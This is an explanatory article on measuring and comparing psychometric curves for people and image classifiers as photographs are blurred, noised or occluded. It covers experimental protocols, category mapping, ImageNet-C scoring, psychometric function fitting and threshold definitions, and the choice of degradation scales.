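# Comparing human and model psychometric curves as images degrade

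## How recognition of degraded images is tested in people and in classifiers

A psychometric curve plots how often an observer answers correctly at each strength of a stimulus. In object recognition, the stimulus is a photograph, which the experimenter degrades in steps, for instance by blurring it, until nobody can tell what it shows. Accuracy starts high on the clear picture, drops at intermediate levels of degradation and ends at the rate expected from guessing. Psychologists have measured people this way since the nineteenth century. Since about 2017, researchers have also drawn these curves for image classifiers, computer programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, to see whether they handle degraded images as people do.

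### What degradation takes away, and what a classifier returns

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights usually follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and the width of that curve in pixels gives the amount of blur. As blur increases, fine detail such as fur, lettering and wheel spokes disappears long before the coarse layout does, so a heavily blurred brown dog is still a brown patch of roughly the right shape.

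Noise adds a random number to every pixel. The sum still contains the original value, but an observer cannot tell how much of it is noise. As noise increases, faint structure disappears before bold shapes do. Strong noise also destroys information outright, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or lighter than white, and one pushed to either limit loses its original value.

Occlusion hides part of an image completely and leaves the rest sharp, so its effect on recognition depends on which part is hidden. A sticker over a dog's head makes the dog harder to recognize than the same sticker on the lawn behind it.

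A classifier takes in an image's pixel values and returns one number for each category in its training data. A final step called the softmax makes these numbers positive and makes them sum to one, so that they can be treated as probabilities. Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They therefore return 1,000 probabilities, and the class with the largest one counts as the answer, with no option for "I don't know". An ordinary classifier also returns the same probabilities every time it receives the same image, whereas a person who sees a faint image twice may well answer differently.

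### One trial

Much of the human data comes from a protocol that Felix Wichmann and colleagues reported in 2017, or from close copies of it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) used it for greyscale conversion, low contrast, noise and eidolon distortion, which scrambles the picture locally. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended it to twelve degradations, including blur. Neither paper tested occlusion.

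The participant sits in a dark room, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the screen. A small square appears at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds for the participant to look at. A photograph about six centimetres across follows for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of patterned noise for 200 milliseconds, then a screen of 16 icons for 1,500 milliseconds. The icons show five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven), and the participant clicks one. The trial lasts 2.2 seconds, and the next one starts whether or not the participant has clicked.

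The exposure is short because the networks in these experiments pass information through their layers only once, from pixels to answer. The brain also has connections running backwards, which a person with time to look can use. People can recognise an ordinary photograph in a single glance of under 200 milliseconds, so the limit should reduce their accuracy on clear images only slightly. The noise patch, or mask, serves the same purpose, because without it the visual system could keep processing the image after the screen had changed. The mask is "1/f" noise, in which coarse structure is strong and fine structure weak, much as in natural photographs. Researchers disagree about whether these measures make the comparison fair.

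Participants are asked to choose one of 16 categories for every image and to guess when unsure. Each category has the same number of images, so an observer who sees nothing useful scores 1/16, or 6.25%, which sets the bottom of the curve. The forced choice also keeps cautious and bold participants comparable, since nobody can decline a hard image. People sometimes miss the deadline, and the experimenters counted those trials as errors. They made up 1.2% of trials in the 2017 paper and an average of 1.91% per experiment in the 2018 paper. Networks never miss the deadline, so this scoring slightly lowers human accuracy relative to theirs.

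No participant saw the same photograph twice within an experiment, and the levels of degradation came in random order. In the blur and noise experiments, eight levels, 16 categories and ten images per combination make 1,280 trials, which take 47 minutes without breaks. Each point on one person's curve is based on 160 answers, so its standard error is about four percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Only five or six people took part in most of the experiments, but each completed many trials, and the 2018 total was 82,880.

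Some details of the stimuli affect how to interpret the results. Before adding noise, the experimenters converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%. This moved the pixel values toward the middle of the range, so a good deal of noise could be added before any pixel reached black or white. Even the "no noise" images were therefore grey and low in contrast. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the pre-trained networks had probably been trained on the clean originals, which may well have raised their scores on the least degraded images. In the first batch of experiments, people saw the full 256 by 256 pixels while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. The later batch gave both the same smaller image.

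Later studies kept the 16 choices but changed other parts of the method. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, still worked in a laboratory and showed exactly the same images to several people, with 90 participants in all. They defend testing few people for many trials because a laboratory controls timing, screen calibration and attention. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, wanted to measure the average person's performance, so they recruited 7,718 participants online, still showing each image for 200 milliseconds. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 19 people in a laboratory but let them look for 2.5 seconds. Their distortions include two that cover parts of the image, one with stickers and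 one with overlapping geometric shapes. Because of these differences in method, the "human curves" from these studies do not measure quite the same thing.

### From 1,000 classes to 16

People cannot choose among the network's 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, and they name objects more broadly, saying "dog" and not "German shepherd". The experimenters therefore mapped the network's classes to the 16 categories used for people. They did this with WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things, so the "German shepherd" class, for example, falls under "dog". In the 2021 version, 227 of the 1,000 classes fall under one of the 16 categories, and the rest are not used.

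The rule for combining class probabilities into a category decision has changed over the years. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues took the most probable class among those linked to a category and answered with its category. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category and chose the category with the largest sum. The 2021 paper averages the probabilities within each category instead.

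The rule for converting a network's class probabilities into a broad category can change the answer. Suppose a network shown a degraded image assigns a probability of 0.003 to each of 100 dog breeds, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01 to three kinds of clock, and 0.06 to the only class of knife. Choosing the single most probable class gives "clock", choosing the category with the largest sum gives "dog" (0.30), and choosing the category with the largest average gives "knife" (0.06). On a clear image, nearly all the probability usually falls on one class, so the three rules give the same answer. Their answers start to differ as the probabilities spread more evenly across classes, which tends to happen when the image is poor.

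The argument for averaging, which Geirhos and colleagues give in the 2021 paper, runs through Bayes' rule. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training images per class, so a network trained on it starts with a prior expectation proportional to the number of classes in a category, and "dog" gets a large head start. The test has equal numbers of images per category, which calls for a prior of 1/16 each. Let category *k* contain *n* classes. Replacing the old prior with the new one divides the probability of every class in *k* by something proportional to *n*, and adding up the results gives

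$$P(k \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \,\in\, k} p(c \mid \text{image}),$$

which is the average. Li and colleagues use the same rule for a different list of 16 categories, drawn from 285 ImageNet classes.

### The usual score: an average over five severities

Machine learning researchers have mostly measured robustness without testing people or plotting psychometric curves. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five fixed severities. Most of the corruptions are everyday problems, such as noise from low light, blur from bad focus or a moving camera, and frost on a lens.

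For each corruption the test adds up a network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

$$\text{Corruption Error} = \frac{E_1+E_2+E_3+E_4+E_5}{E_1^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_2^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_3^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_4^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_5^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The headline figure is the mean over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, so it makes about three quarters as many errors. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes scores on easy and hard corruptions more comparable. Other benchmarks skip this step. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests systems that answer questions about pictures, averages accuracy over the severities and warns that the result may not suit every evaluation of robustness.

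Either way, the order of the five numbers drops out. Here are two made-up systems facing the same corruption, with accuracy in percent:

| | Clean image | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Average of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 35 | 60 |
| System B | 95 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 15 | 8 | 60 |

System A's accuracy falls gradually as severity increases, while System B's barely drops up to severity 3 and is close to chance by severity 5. Their average accuracies are equal, as are their Corruption Errors, and both fall below 50% correct at nearly the same point, between severities 3 and 4. The difference still matters a great deal when choosing between them. B is much better in mild conditions, at 92% correct against 73% over the first three severities, but it is nearly useless in bad ones, and its early accuracy gives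 little sign of the drop.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw that one average was not enough, so they added a second score that subtracts the error on clean images before summing. Networks had improved a lot from AlexNet to ResNet on the first score but hardly at all on the second. But the second score also sums over severities, and since A and B have the same clean accuracy, it cannot distinguish them either. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) criticizes scores of this type in general for masking how fast performance falls as severity rises.

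The tie also depends on which severity levels are averaged. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. That is sensible, but leaving severity 5 out of the table would raise A's average to 66 and B's to 73. B would then look clearly more robust, although neither system had changed.

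### Keeping the whole curve

The obvious remedy is to keep all the points, and psychology has long had tools for this. In the early 1830s, Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments on touch looked for the smallest difference in a stimulus that a person could notice. Gustav Fechner built on them in 1860 and named the field psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on physical stimuli. One of its oldest methods, described in 1852, presents fixed stimulus levels in random order and records the proportion of successes at each, as the 16-category protocol does. In computer vision, thorough comparisons of human and network behaviour were still relatively rare when Geirhos and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2017. They found that the accuracy of both people and networks followed the S-shape familiar from psychophysics between light and heavy eidolon distortion, though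 they only joined neighbouring points with straight lines to find where accuracy crossed 50%.

Others have since fitted smooth curves with a few adjustable parameters to models' answers. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) does this for language models that accept images by asking whether they can see a pattern at various contrasts. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) fits the same family of curves to a model and to people who judged differences in correlation, and finds the model close to the human average. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares people with ImageNet classifiers on pictures that lie between a duck and a rabbit. The researchers had to add variability to the classifiers' answers by drawing simulated answers at random from each classifier's probabilities.

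That last step raises the first of two open questions, which is whether curve-fitting methods that psychologists devised for inconsistent human observers also work for a program that gives the same answer every time.

The second question is whether matching the human curve, over the whole range from clear to unrecognisable images, is a better test of human-like robustness than matching human accuracy. In 2018 people were more accurate than all three networks under nearly every degradation. By 2021 the best models were more accurate than people with brief viewing on most of the test sets, and in 2025 Li and colleagues found that the best models equalled or outperformed the best human observers. High accuracy therefore no longer indicates that a model sees as people do.

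## The psychometric function and how it is fitted

Geirhos and colleagues (2017) joined accuracy scores with straight lines. A threshold read off such a line depends only on the scores on either side of it, and each of those is a few points off by chance. Psychophysicists prefer to fit one smooth function to all the answers. The usual guide is a pair of papers by Wichmann and Hill (2001), both called *The psychometric function*. The first explains how to fit the curve and check the fit, and the second covers the uncertainty of the result.

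### The formula

Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, describe version 4 of psignifit, a free fitting program. Apart from one letter, they write the function as

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x;\,m,w)$$

Here *x* is the amount of signal left in the image, and ψ(*x*) is the probability of a correct answer at that level. The curve rises from left to right because *x* measures signal rather than degradation. An experimenter who has recorded blur widths in pixels can, for example, use their negatives as *x*.

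*F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and describes how recognition improves with signal. Its position is set by the midpoint *m*, the signal level at which *F* equals 0.5. Its steepness is set by the width *w*, the distance along the signal axis from *F* = 0.05 to *F* = 0.95.

The guess rate γ is the lower limit of ψ. The experimenter fixes it in advance at the chance score, which is 0.0625 with 16 categories. The lapse rate λ is the proportion of errors that remain however clear the image is, so the upper limit of ψ is 1 − λ. The factor (1 − γ − λ) scales *F* to fit between these limits.

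The same formula follows from a simple story about single trials. Suppose the observer misses the image altogether on a fraction π of trials and guesses, with probability γ of being right. On the other trials the observer recognises the object with probability *F* and guesses when recognition fails. Adding up the ways of being right gives

$$\psi = \pi\gamma + (1-\pi)\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)F] = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)F, \qquad \lambda = \pi(1-\gamma)$$

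A lapse rate of 2% means that the observer missed about 2.1% of the images in a 16-way task, where almost every blind guess is wrong, but 4% in a two-way task, where half the blind guesses are right.

*F* itself can take several forms. The three commonest, with *m* and *w* defined as above, are

$$\text{logistic:}\quad F = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5.89\,(x-m)/w}}$$

$$\text{cumulative Gaussian:}\quad F = \Phi\!\left(3.29\,\frac{x-m}{w}\right)$$

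$$\text{Weibull:}\quad F = 1-\exp\!\left(-\ln 2\cdot e^{\,4.07\,(\ln x-m)/w}\right)$$

Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The constants 5.89, 3.29 and 4.07 scale each curve so that it goes from 0.05 to 0.95 over exactly one width. The logistic and the Gaussian are symmetric about the midpoint and look almost alike. The Weibull uses the logarithm of the signal, so it needs a scale on which zero means no signal. On a logarithmic axis, it rises slowly from its lower limit and approaches its upper limit quickly. Many papers, including Wichmann and Hill's, write it in an older form, 1 − exp(−(*x*/α)^β), in which β equals 4.07/*w*.

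Slope is inversely proportional to width. At the midpoint the slope of *F* is 1.47/*w* for the logistic, 1.31/*w* for the Gaussian and 1.41/*w* per unit of ln *x* for the Weibull. Schütt and colleagues prefer the width because it has the same units as the signal and the same meaning whichever *F* one picks. The slope of ψ, the plotted curve, is smaller than the slope of *F* by the factor (1 − γ − λ). Two observers with equal widths but different lapse rates therefore have different slopes of ψ, so a paper that reports slopes should specify which slope it uses. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, the duck and rabbit study, reports the slope of ψ. Slope is harder to interpret for a program that always gives the same answer to the same image.

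### Choosing levels and trial numbers

The experimenter first chooses the signal levels and the number of trials at each. In the second of their companion papers, Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe a typical data set as having 4 to 10 levels with 20 to 100 trials each. Their simulations suggest that 120 trials in total are too few to estimate thresholds and slopes reliably for some arrangements of levels. The 16-category blur and noise experiments, with 1,280 trials per participant, are well above this number.

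The placement of the stimulus levels matters about as much as the number of trials. Wichmann and Hill simulated an observer in a two-choice task with six levels, arranged in seven different ways. In one arrangement, the observer scored below 80% correct at every level. With 120 trials, moving one of those levels from 75% correct to 95% correct narrowed the confidence interval for the threshold by more than two thirds.

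This is a little surprising, since the threshold in question was near 75% correct. It happens because scores close to perfect vary little by chance. With 160 trials, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for a score near 50% and 1.7 for a score near 95%. A point near the top therefore constrains the curve more, and the threshold depends on the whole curve. Experiments with degraded photographs would benefit from including some nearly clean images, even when only the middle of the curve is of interest.

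### Finding the best curve

Suppose the observer answers *n* trials at level *x* and gets *k* right. If every trial is independent and has the same chance ψ(*x*) of success, *k* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a bent coin. The likelihood of a candidate curve is the probability that it gives to the answers that actually came in. Multiplying over all levels and taking logarithms gives

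$$\ell(m,w,\lambda) = \sum_i \left[k_i \ln \psi(x_i) + (n_i-k_i)\ln\bigl(1-\psi(x_i)\bigr)\right] + \text{constant}$$

At a level with 96 correct answers in 160 trials (60%), a curve that predicts 58% correct contributes −107.8 to the log-likelihood, and one that predicts 50% contributes −110.9. The difference of 3.1 means the first curve makes this result about 22 times as probable as the second does.

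The maximum likelihood estimates are the values of *m*, *w* and λ that make the sum as large as possible. A search routine starts from a rough guess, tries nearby values and moves to those that give a larger sum, stopping when no step increases it.

The fit needs a limit on the lapse rate, λ. Without one, it sometimes returns a negative λ, which would mean scoring above 100%, or a large λ only because the experimenter tested no clear images. Wichmann and Hill keep λ between 0 and 0.06. Fixing it at zero is worse, because one careless error on a clear image can then flatten the whole curve. Their range suits trained people looking for faint patterns, but not an observer, human or program, that misnames 15% of clean photographs, because the fit then has to account for the extra errors by widening the curve.

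Schütt and colleagues saw this when they compared the older psignifit, which limited the lapse rate to 5% by default, with version 4 on 489 data sets from contrast experiments. The two programs' results differed by more than 20% on 63 of the data sets. In 45 of those, the lapse rate was well above the old limit, and the older program had fitted too wide a curve.

Psignifit 4 replaces the hard limit with Bayesian estimation. The user chooses a prior, which gives the plausibility of each parameter value before seeing the data, or accepts the program's default. The program multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which is the plausibility of each combination of parameter values after seeing the data. The default prior for λ peaks at zero and has a mean of about 9%, so it gives more weight to small lapse rates without ruling out large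 ones.

The program first evaluates the posterior on a coarse grid of parameter values. It then discards the regions that hold almost no probability and repeats the calculation on a finer grid, with 40 values each for midpoint and width and 20 for each of the other parameters. It reports the most probable combination of values as its estimate, rather than the posterior mean, which Schütt and colleagues found often gave badly biased widths with fewer than 200 to 300 trials.

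By default, the program derives its priors for midpoint and width from the levels tested. It gives equal prior weight to every midpoint inside the tested range, decreasing weight to midpoints outside it, and none to those more than half the range beyond either end. This is sensible when an experimenter has chosen levels to bracket a person's threshold. But if a robust classifier still recognises nearly everything at the hardest level tested, its true midpoint may lie outside the permitted region, and the program will still return an estimate. Adding harder levels is the proper fix, though a wider prior at least shows how uncertain the midpoint is.

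### How uncertain the result is

Two data sets from the same observer never give quite the same curve, so a threshold needs a confidence interval. Wichmann and Hill recommend the parametric bootstrap, in which the experimenter treats the fitted curve as the true one, simulates the whole experiment at least a thousand times with the same stimulus levels and trial numbers, and fits a new curve to each simulated data set. In the simplest version, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the simulated thresholds.

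Since the fitted curve is only an estimate, they also repeat the simulation from eight neighbouring pairs of parameter values and report the widest of the nine intervals. Later work, which Schütt and colleagues review, found that bootstrap intervals for psychometric functions can still be too narrow. The Bayesian approach takes the interval directly from the posterior. Given the model and the prior, the true threshold lies inside a 95% credible interval with 95% probability.

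For a classifier, the *n* trials are *n* different images. The interval around its threshold therefore estimates how much the threshold might change with another sample of photographs, not with repeated showings of the same ones.

### Checking the fit by deviance

The best curve in a family can still be a bad one. The usual check is the deviance, which compares the fitted curve with a model that is free to match the score at every level exactly:

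$$D = 2\sum_i \left[k_i \ln\frac{k_i}{n_i\,\psi(x_i)} + (n_i-k_i)\ln\frac{n_i-k_i}{n_i\,(1-\psi(x_i))}\right]$$

A deviance of zero means the curve passes through every point. If the answers are binomial and the curve is right, each level adds about 1. In the example with 96 correct out of 160, the curve that predicts 58% adds 0.26, and the one that predicts 50% adds 6.4, which is a sign of a poor fit.

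Textbooks give cut-offs for deciding when *D* is too large, based on the chi-square distribution that *D* follows when there are many trials per level. Wichmann and Hill show that psychophysical data are often too sparse for these cut-offs to be reliable. In one of their simulations, with 60 levels and two trials at each, the textbook cut-off would have wrongly rejected 31% of good data sets. In another, with the same numbers of levels and trials but higher scores, it would have missed 95% of the data sets that should have been rejected. They found that substantial errors of this kind are normal with fewer than 20 trials per level. Their alternative is to simulate 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve, compute *D* for each, and compare the real data set's *D* with the simulated values.

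The total deviance can also be acceptable when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Wichmann and Hill give a real data set with ten levels and a deviance of 8.34, which is an ordinary value. But the points lay mostly above the curve where it was low and below it where it was high. This pattern almost never appeared in data simulated from the fitted curve, so they rejected the Weibull for that observer.

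The duck and rabbit study fitted the same logistic function to people and classifiers at six settings of the image generator. The mean deviance was between 2.0 and 3.2 for people and between 1.0 and 6.0 for the eight classifiers, and only one value, for AlexNet, exceeded the textbook cut-off of 5.99. The study reports the fits as acceptable. But each curve was fitted to only 50 answers, from ten images at each of five levels. With so few answers, the chi-square cut-off is unreliable and the test would seldom detect a wrong curve. The deviances show that the fits were not badly wrong, but they are weak evidence that the logistic is the right shape for either people or classifiers.

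### When the answers scatter too much

The binomial model assumes that the chance of success at a given level stays the same from trial to trial. But people get tired, lose concentration, improve with practice and let the previous answer influence the next. Their scores then scatter around the curve more than the model predicts (overdispersion). The fitted curve may still be about right, but intervals based on the binomial model will be too narrow. The older advice was to reject such data sets.

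Schütt and colleagues built the extra scatter into the model instead. In their beta-binomial version, the chance of success is drawn afresh for each block, meaning a group of trials at one level. The draws come from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, whose average is ψ(*x*). A fifth parameter, η, also between 0 and 1, sets how far they spread. The variance of the proportion correct in a block of *n* trials becomes

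$$\frac{\psi(1-\psi)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,\eta^2\bigr]$$

When η is 0, this reduces to the binomial variance. With 160 trials and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points when η is 0, 6.4 when η is 0.1, and 10.7 when η is 0.2. In the last case, adding trials to the same block hardly helps, because the standard error can never fall below 10 points, which is η times the standard deviation of a single trial.

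In tests of this remedy on simulated observers with η = 0.2, between 92% and 97% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. With η = 0.5, which was more extreme than anything in the contrast data sets, coverage for the threshold dropped to around 80% when the trials came in blocks. On 293 real data sets with no sign of excess scatter, the program estimated η as practically zero, so it did not widen the intervals unnecessarily. However, the program cannot identify the source of the scatter, and it needs about ten blocks or more to estimate η, so an experiment with eight levels, pooled into one block each, has slightly too few.

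Photographs add a source of scatter that plain contrast patterns lack, because some photographs are much harder than others. Schütt and colleagues warn against pooling answers freely in such cases. If five people each see the same 100 images at one blur level, they give 500 answers. When nearly everyone gets certain images wrong, the five answers to an image tend to agree, and another 100 images could produce a rather different score. With each image counted as a block of five and η set at 0.5, the bracket in the formula equals 2, so the 500 answers are worth only 250 independent ones. A classifier shown one image ten times gives the same answer each time, which corresponds to η = 1, and the nine repeats add no information.

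### Fixed levels or an adaptive procedure

Everything so far assumes levels fixed in advance. Adaptive procedures instead set each level based on the observer's earlier answers. A simple staircase lowers the signal after two correct answers in a row and raises it after each error, and it settles at the level where the observer is right about 71% of the time. QUEST, a more elaborate procedure, updates an estimate of the threshold after each answer and presents the next stimulus close to that estimate.

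Adaptive methods such as QUEST save trials. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) wanted a separate threshold for each of 300 photographs, to train a network that marks visible editing errors. They brightened or darkened one object in a photograph and asked people to pick the untouched version from a pair. QUEST needed only about 20 trials per person and photograph, and they spread the photographs over 120 people. Running 160 trials at each of eight fixed levels would have taken 64 times as many trials.

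Twenty answers clustered around the threshold provide little information about the slope and almost none about the lapse rate, and Dolhasz and colleagues used a formula with no lapse-rate parameter, λ. The clustering is not ideal even for estimating the threshold, because a point near the ceiling contributes so much to that estimate. Adaptive data are also poorly suited to psignifit 4. They often contain a single trial at each level, which makes overdispersion impossible to detect, and they may cover so little of the axis that the user has to set the priors by hand.

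Fixed levels also help when comparing people with classifiers, because every observer can be shown the same images at the same levels. The raw scores then remain comparable even if the fit turns out to be poor. Keeping the number of trials low hardly matters for a classifier, since it can process every image at every level.

### Thresholds in a 16-way task

An experimenter may define the threshold as the midpoint *m* of the fitted curve, or as the signal at which ψ reaches a fixed score such as 50% correct. At the midpoint, *F* is 0.5, so the observer's score is γ + (1 − γ − λ)/2, which depends on the lapse rate λ.

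Two invented observers perform a 16-way task, with γ = 0.0625. Both have a logistic *F* with its midpoint at 0.40 and a width of 0.50, on a scale from 0 for no signal to 1 for the clean image. They differ only in lapse rate, which is 0.02 for observer A and 0.15 for observer B. At the midpoint, A scores 0.0625 + 0.9175/2, or 52.1% correct, and B scores 0.0625 + 0.7875/2, or 45.6%.

Setting ψ to 50% and solving the formula for *F* gives 0.4375/0.9175 = 0.477 for A and 0.4375/0.7875 = 0.556 for B, so A reaches 50% at a signal slightly below the midpoint and B at one slightly above it.

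| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Highest possible score | 98% | 85% |
| Score at the midpoint | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Signal at the midpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Signal needed for 50% correct | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Signal needed for 75% correct | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Signal needed for 90% correct | 0.60 | never reached |

The two observers have the same midpoint, so by that measure they tolerate degradation equally well. But B needs more signal to reach a given percentage correct. The gap widens as the percentage rises, and B never reaches 90%, so it has no threshold there. Both measures are valid. The midpoint separates the effect of degradation from errors the observer would make anyway, while the 50% threshold is the amount of signal needed to be right half the time. Quoting the midpoint for one observer and the 50% threshold for the other is a mistake, as is comparing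 50% thresholds and attributing the whole difference to blur.

Setting the threshold near the midpoint of the curve also makes the width of its confidence interval depend less on the choice of *F*, which is arbitrary. Wichmann and Hill fitted four different forms of *F* to simulated data. At the midpoint, the number of trials and the placement of stimulus levels accounted for nearly 99% of the variation in interval width. At *F* = 0.2 they accounted for only 84%, and the choice of function had more influence than the placement of levels. A 50% criterion in a 16-way task is close enough to the midpoint to keep most of this advantage, unless the lapse rate is very high.

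### One function and one criterion for both observers

The choice of *F* can matter even when the rival curves seem interchangeable. Wichmann and Hill fitted a Weibull and a logistic to the same simulated data set of 120 trials. Calculated from their published parameters, the midpoints are about 7.5 for the Weibull and 7.8 for the logistic, a difference of about 3%. The slopes of *F* at those midpoints are about 0.16 and 0.25. A researcher who fitted the Weibull to a person's answers and the logistic to a classifier's would therefore report that the classifier's curve was more than 50% steeper, even if their answers were the same.

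The criterion can mislead in the same way. Suppose an observer in a two-way task has a Weibull curve with β = 2. The staircase described above, which settles near 71% correct, would put this observer's threshold about 12% lower than a fitted curve read at 75% correct. If the staircase threshold came from an old human experiment and the 75% threshold from a new model, that 12% gap would look like a difference between human and machine.

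*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, the 2026 study of scatter plots, faced a problem of this kind. Its human data came from an earlier experiment by Harrison and colleagues, who showed people two scatter plots and asked which had the higher correlation. They measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest gap in correlation that people can reliably detect, using a rule for when a run of trials had converged. The new study's model makes the same judgement from about 1,000 statistics of each image. For every simulated participant and each of six starting correlations, the researchers fitted a Weibull function to the model's right and wrong answers and read off the gap at which the model was right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

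Before comparing the model's thresholds with human ones, they refitted the individual human responses using the same Weibull function and 75% criterion. The refitted human thresholds agreed with the published ones, so the old convergence rule had not distorted them in this case. At all six correlations, the model's threshold fell within the 95% confidence interval of the human mean or very close to it. Because the human and model data had gone through the same analysis, a difference in method could not explain the agreement or hide a disagreement. This check was possible only because the earlier experiment's trial-by-trial responses were still available, since a threshold cannot be refitted without them.

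## How the amount of degradation is measured

Human and model thresholds can be compared only if the horizontal axis means the same thing for both. If level 5 is mild blur for one observer and severe blur for the other, the comparison is meaningless, even if both curves fit well and use the same formula and criterion. Researchers can choose from several scales, but none suits every kind of degradation.

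### Blur in pixels and in degrees

The simplest measure of blur is σ, the width in pixels of the bell-shaped curve used to blur the image. The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the image. A blur of 2.5 pixels on a 256-pixel photograph degrades it as much as a blur of 5 pixels degrades a 512-pixel copy.

Blur can be described in terms of spatial frequency, the number of cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) that fit into a given distance. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern with *f* cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²*f*²), so it halves the contrast at *f* = 0.187/σ. With σ = 2.5, that is 0.075 cycles per pixel, or about 19 cycles across a 256-pixel picture.

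For a person, the size of the picture on the retina matters too, so vision scientists measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. In the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, 256 pixels spanned 3 degrees, or about 85 pixels per degree. A 2.5-pixel blur on that screen halves contrast at 6.4 cycles per degree. Viewed from half the distance, the same blur would halve contrast at 3.2 cycles per degree. A classifier has no viewing distance, so comparisons between people and classifiers use cycles per picture. Converting to degrees requires a known screen and a fixed viewing distance. The online participants of Shen and colleagues each used their own screen, so the blur levels in that study cannot be converted exactly to degrees.

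Degrees matter because the eye and the first stages of the visual system remove fine detail themselves. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used published measurements of how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths to find the Gaussian blur that best imitates this sensitivity. For a 200-millisecond exposure at the viewing distance above, the best match was a blur of about 2.5 pixels. When they applied this blur to a classifier's input images, its errors became more like people's. The blur also lowered the classifier's overall accuracy to the human level, which by itself allows closer agreement, so the improvement does not prove that the filter copies the eye.

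If human vision acts roughly like a Gaussian blur 2.5 pixels wide, slightly blurring an image adds much less to the total blur for people than for classifiers. Two Gaussian blurs in succession act like a single one of width √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so adding 1 pixel of blur to a sharp picture raises the total from 0 to 1 pixel for a classifier, but only from 2.5 to 2.7 for a person. With 10 pixels of added blur, the totals are nearly equal, at 10 and 10.3. Researchers don't need to correct for this difference when comparing whole observers, since the eye is part of the person, but they should filter the network's images first if they want to compare what the brain and the network do with the same information. The filter should suit the exposure time, because human sensitivity to fine detail changes when people look for longer.

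### Noise as a share of the picture

For noise, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, used the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, or SSNR. They mixed each photograph *S* with a picture of pure noise *N*:

$$T = w\,S + (1-w)\,N$$

The SSNR is the weight *w* given to the photograph. It is 1 for the clean photograph and 0 for noise alone, whereas the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio has no upper limit. The pixel noise had a mean of 127.5, the middle of the grey scale from 0 to 255, and a standard deviation of 42.5. Since the degraded image *T* is a weighted average of the photograph and the noise, a pixel can fall outside this scale only if its noise value does, so clipping alters fewer than 3 pixels in 1,000.

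Lowering *w* reduces the object's contrast and strengthens the noise. At an SSNR of 0.25, the object keeps a quarter of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 grey levels. Geirhos and colleagues kept the contrast at 30% in their noise experiments while they increased the noise. An observer with particular trouble at low contrast would therefore do worse on Jang's scale than on theirs, even if the noise itself affected everyone equally.

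### What a change of axis does to a curve

Suppose two researchers plot the same answers, one against *x* and the other against *y* = *g*(*x*), where *g* always increases and is the same for every image and observer. An observer who reaches 50% correct at *x*₅₀ now reaches it at *g*(*x*₅₀). If A's threshold was below B's, it still is. The guess rate and the lapse rate stay the same, because they are heights on the vertical axis. By the chain rule, the slope becomes

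$$\frac{d\psi}{dy} = \frac{d\psi/dx}{g'(x)}$$

Slopes are therefore divided by *g*′(*x*), which usually differs from one threshold to another.

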